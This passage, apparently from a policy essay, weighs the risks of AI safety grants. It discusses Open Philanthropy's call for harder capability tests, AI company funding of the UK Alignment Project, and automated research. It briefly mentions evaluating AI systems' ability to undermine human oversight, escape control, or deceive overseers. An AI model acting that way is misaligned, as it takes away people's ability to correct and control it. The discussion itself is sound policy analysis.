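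For most such grants, the chance that the research removes a bottleneck matters more than whether Christiano or Habryka is right about how much ChatGPT's release sped up AGI. A project with a 1% chance of speeding up AGI as much as that release did has an expected speedup of about 2–7 hours on Christiano's figures and 13–27 hours on Habryka's. If the chance is 0.01%, both fall to minutes. Habryka can therefore hold his position without opposing learning theory in general, and he recommended the $100,000 grant to Vanessa Kosoy described earlier.

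### Harder tests of capability

In 2025 Open Philanthropy requested proposals for better tests of what AI systems can do, separately from its call for technical safety research, and offered $200,000 to $5 million per grant. It argued that AI governance depends on measurement. A company might promise to pause training if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, but the promise does little good if nobody can detect that ability. Better tests might also settle some arguments about risk. For instance, people who doubt that AI could escape human control often doubt that it will be able to plan far ahead.

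Open Philanthropy wanted tests on which a high score would be strong evidence that a model could cause serious harm. The tasks would probably have to challenge world-class experts and take them days or longer. Priorities included automated AI research, hacking and the ability to undermine human oversight. The request also covered the science of measurement, including "Scaling trends for everything", a heading that the technical safety call lacked. Applicants could study how abilities grow with model size and computing power, or whether cheap tests can predict complex abilities that emerge later. The abilities studied didn't have to be dangerous, as long as the findings might apply to dangerous ones.

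The main worry about such tests is that developers will train their models to do well on them. Richardson made this objection to Epoch's benchmark, as described earlier. Open Philanthropy evidently saw the danger, because it invited proposals for guidance on how to avoid "turning dangerous capabilities into optimization targets". But its criteria for a new benchmark did not include a plan for avoiding this.

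Some features that make a test more informative also make it a better training tool. Open Philanthropy preferred tests with fine-grained scores over those with only a pass or fail, and it preferred tasks that give a model feedback as it works. A developer using reinforcement learning would want both, since a model can learn more from partial credit than from a long series of zeros. Open Philanthropy also asked how much performance improves with each additional investment in prompts, tools and training, which a developer needs to know when setting a budget.

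Because models may have seen test questions in advance, Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to keep part of each test private and compare scores on the public and private parts. This can expose memorisation, but a developer can still write thousands of similar tasks and train a model on them. If the training works, the model will do well on the private questions too, because it will have become better at hacking or AI research.

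A supporter of the tests can reply that companies already have their own targets. Open Philanthropy noted that companies have strong economic reasons to improve their models at AI research, so an outside test of that ability may do little to advance capabilities while showing governments what the models can do. Companies also have little reason to train a model to deceive its overseers. The objection is more serious for abilities that are valuable but hard for companies to measure. A possible example from Open Philanthropy's list is adapting quickly to unfamiliar, competitive environments, which could help a rogue AI but would also help an ordinary AI agent used in business.

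A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum disputed the benefit, calling AI companies' safety frameworks "safety-washing" and saying that tests such as Cybench, for hacking, and RE-Bench, for AI research, could not inform any real decision. Open Philanthropy's representative replied that companies weren't the main audience and that voluntary frameworks shouldn't determine how companies release AI in the long run. The representative called the two tests useful but imperfect and said they needed to become harder and more reliable.

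British and American government institutes used Cybench when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. That is evidence that officials want such tests, though it doesn't show that a score ever changed a decision. The tests can also become outdated quickly. Models scored below 2% on FrontierMath when it came out, but OpenAI soon reported 25% for its o3 model, and newer models score much higher. If officials don't act on a test before it becomes outdated, s will be close to zero, and even a small c could make the grant a mistake.

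### Money from AI companies

Companies that build AI also help pay for outside safety research. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services backed the Alignment Project from its launch in July 2025, with Amazon offering up to £5 million in computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million total.

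An AI company profits from better models, so it may well choose a lower w than a funder who fears faster progress. If the company helps select projects, it could approve work that another reviewer would refuse, even if everyone involved is honest. The donor who objected to the Long-Term Future Fund's ties to Anthropic had a related worry.

The project's rules allow this, since each funder may score applications by its own criteria. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, funders other than the government may also set different contract terms. The institute's longer guidance also lets partners remove applicants who fail background checks. By contrast, NSF let its outside funders observe reviews but made the decisions itself.

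The Alignment Project had safeguards. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The advisory board includes the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, other academics, and a Google DeepMind scientist. But the rule that keeps research sponsors off the final panel doesn't make the panel independent of the funders, and the guidance includes no conflict-of-interest rule for funders.

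OpenAI's assurance that its money would not influence the selection is plausible because applications closed in September 2025, about five months before the company announced its support. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the grant allowed more of the already vetted projects to be funded. The assurance doesn't cover Anthropic, which was a member from the beginning. Anthropic had the right to score applications but may never have used it, and its contribution alone is not evidence that it did.

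The optimiser grant mentioned earlier also doesn't show that a company influenced the choice. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The UK AI Security Institute hopes this will let people predict which solution a network will reach and steer it towards aligned ones. The team will also test whether the method speeds up training, which AI companies would welcome, but the institute had already included questions about optimisers in its own agenda before OpenAI joined.

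Press criticism of the project has mostly been about its size. Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, called £27 million "a rounding error" compared with the trillions going into AI development, and questioned how seriously the companies and the government were taking the effort. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported that some researchers doubted whether voluntary coalitions could keep up while companies controlled access to the most powerful systems. Neither article accuses a company of influencing the selection.

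Companies may gain more influence by providing access than by giving money. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government is putting £100 million into an AI biosecurity lab, and that the two companies will contribute up to £200 million in credits and model access instead of cash. A team can use cash to buy computing power elsewhere, but if it has built its experiments around one company's model, it may have to stop if the company withdraws that model. Funders therefore have good reason to publish the terms of such gifts, including who can end the access and whether the company can see results early.

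### When companies automate their own research

If AI companies can automate much of their research, a single outside grant may no longer matter much. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and it has not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

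It is unsurprising that Claude's share of the work could rise to 26% without doubling Anthropic's pace. If that figure measures working time, and Claude did its share instantly while everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74% of the original time, a speedup of about 35%. Doubling the pace would require saving half the time.

This trend may mean that outside results will add little to capabilities, because companies will soon find the same things themselves. Christiano's argument about RLHF lends some support to this view, although he made it in 2023. If safety researchers accidentally contribute only a small share of AI progress, automated research at companies should shrink that share further.

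The opposite inference is that companies will adopt outside results faster. A useful theorem about training may now go unnoticed because no engineer has time to read it. An AI agent could read every new paper, try the promising ideas on small models and report the ones that worked. Open Philanthropy expected AI research to be easier to automate than most other research because experiments give quick feedback and need little physical work. Those features would also make published ideas quick and easy to test.

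Both inferences can be put into one formula. Let T be the time companies would need to find a result themselves, and a the time they need to adopt it once somebody publishes it. The grant then gives them a lead of

L = T − a

or no lead if a is larger than T. The table uses invented figures, in months.

| Situation | T | a | Lead from the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 12 | 6 | 6 |
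| Only discovery becomes faster | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Only adoption becomes faster | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Both become twice as fast | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Whether AI agents make published research more or less useful to developers probably depends on the kind of research. Agents that can run many cheap experiments should be good at finding better learning rates, so a grant to study learning rates would soon give companies almost no head start. A difficult theorem about inductive bias might still take years to find but only days to try out, so publishing it would help developers more than it does now.

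Automation affects the safety benefit too. OpenAI argues that companies have no comparative advantage in many kinds of alignment research, and that independent conceptual work would be especially important if today's main methods stopped scaling. If so, T may remain long for such work, and outside grants could still contribute a lot to safety. But a company will readily use a discovery that makes training cheaper, while it may ignore one that makes a model safer but slower, even if its agents could implement it quickly. Faster adoption could therefore raise c more than s.

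Funders have said little publicly about which inference they accept. ARIA came close when it cited rapid progress at the frontier as a reason to stop investing in specialised AI systems, but it was explaining a change of programme, not assessing the harm from published research. A reviewer could roughly estimate T by giving the research question to a current AI agent before approving a grant. If the agent made good progress in a week, companies with stronger models could probably do the same, and the grant would add little to either safety or capabilities.
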